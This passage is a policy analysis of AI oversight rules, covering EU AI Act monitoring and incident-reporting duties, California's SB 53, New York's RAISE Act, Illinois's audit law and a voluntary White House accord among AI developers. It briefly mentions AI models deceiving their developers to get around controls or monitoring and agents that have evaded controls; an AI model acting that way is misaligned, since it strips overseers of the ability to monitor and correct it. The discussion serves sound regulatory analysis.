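Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers where relevant. This is behaviour monitoring, but its stated purpose is to let the provider judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documents, but an inspector could confirm that the plan exists without learning how well the system works.

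Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The two articles address a problem that Stein and Dunlop described, in which the developer understands the system but the deployer has the evidence of its effects. The weak point is the provider's instructions, because employers who aren't told to record which applicants got jobs may never collect the figures that would reveal a biased tool. The provider has little reason to request evidence that could embarrass it.

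Article 73 is the part most clearly about outcomes. Providers must report a "serious incident", which means a fault that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report once it finds a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

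A hiring tool that unlawfully discriminated could cause a reportable incident under the third heading. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires no action after a bad bias audit. Such discrimination is hard to recognise as an incident, though. Suppose 500 employers use the same tool, and at each one it rejects two more women a year than it should. No employer would see anything odd in its own figures, even though the total is 1,000 women a year. Only someone who combined the records could establish the causal link, and under Article 73 the provider reports incidents it has linked to its system. These duties would probably not apply to the electricity supplier's billing assistant, because answering questions about bills is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

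These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In 2026, European lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, so in practice they will not take effect until the rules that define those systems do.

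None of the three articles requires an outside monitor. Providers monitor their own products, and independent oversight comes from national authorities, which can demand documents and, in limited circumstances, source code. An authority with only a few technical staff will mostly depend on what providers report.

Signatories of the White House accord that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU already have separate duties there. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. It is unclear how far these rules apply to models that a company uses only internally.

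### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on documents. Developers that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

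The law gives these documents some force by requiring a developer to follow its own framework and prohibiting false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework, and can make it easier to follow by keeping it vague.

Developers must report outcomes when something goes badly wrong. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns actual harm, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside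 a test designed to provoke it. An intrusion like July's, which injured nobody, would be reportable only under that last provision, and lawyers could dispute whether it applied. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gradually made thousands of people lonelier.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

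A shorter deadline helps the authorities respond, but it cannot make a company notice an incident. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in a year. One has good monitoring and finds 16, while the other has poor monitoring and finds four. Each reports everything it finds, so the second appears four times safer. A regulator who judges companies by their incident counts would penalise the company with better monitoring. To avoid this, the regulator needs an estimate of how many incidents each company misses, and neither state requires an independent audit that could provide one.

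Illinois comes closer with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Their value as evidence will depend on what the auditors test. If they only compare a company's procedures with its published framework, they will be checking compliance with rules the company wrote. The regulator will be able to interpret the incident reports if auditors also measure the monitoring's sensitivity, meaning the share of incidents it detects.

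For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million state fine is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could be fined up to $600 million. The state fines are too small to deter such a company by themselves, though an official finding that it had lied about safety could drive customers away.

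### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

The accord's main advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the timetable, all six will have an auditor three months after signing, a year before Illinois's compulsory audits start. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will take effect more than six and a half years later, after developers have replaced their models several times.

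The companies can also work out technical details that legislators would struggle with, because they know which logs exist, which safeguards interfere with a test and how their agents have evaded controls before. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards as models improve, which they can do without waiting for new legislation. Europe's delay shows how hard it is to write such rules in advance. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

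Critics mostly object that the accord leaves too much to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that it lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, says that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and he called the accord "morally binding".

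The lack of a penalty matters most when safety is expensive. Suppose a thorough audit would delay a company's new model by six weeks while its rivals used lenient auditors and launched on time. The careful company would lose sales and gain little, because customers could not tell the audits apart. All six companies might prefer strict audits for everyone and still choose lenient ones for themselves. A binding rule solves this problem by imposing the same delay on every company, including those that never signed the accord.

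*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than they published, particularly on security. They still show that signing a commitment has not reliably led companies to demonstrate that they kept it.

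The government could apply pressure without a new law. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Trump has also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety. However, the officials applying this pressure would belong to an administration with close ties to the industry. The Straits Times notes that Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. The donation does not prove favouritism, but a regulator with a fixed legal mandate would have less discretion to favour companies.

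Speed and technical knowledge are good reasons to let companies help write the tests, but much weaker reasons to let each company choose its auditor, set the fee and keep the report, because those decisions require no special knowledge of AI. The signatories accepted that turning the accord into law may eventually make sense. A short law could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a common fund and require a public summary that states the assurance level, while letting the tests change as often as the models do. Until then, any of the six companies could publish its auditor's contract on the day it signs.
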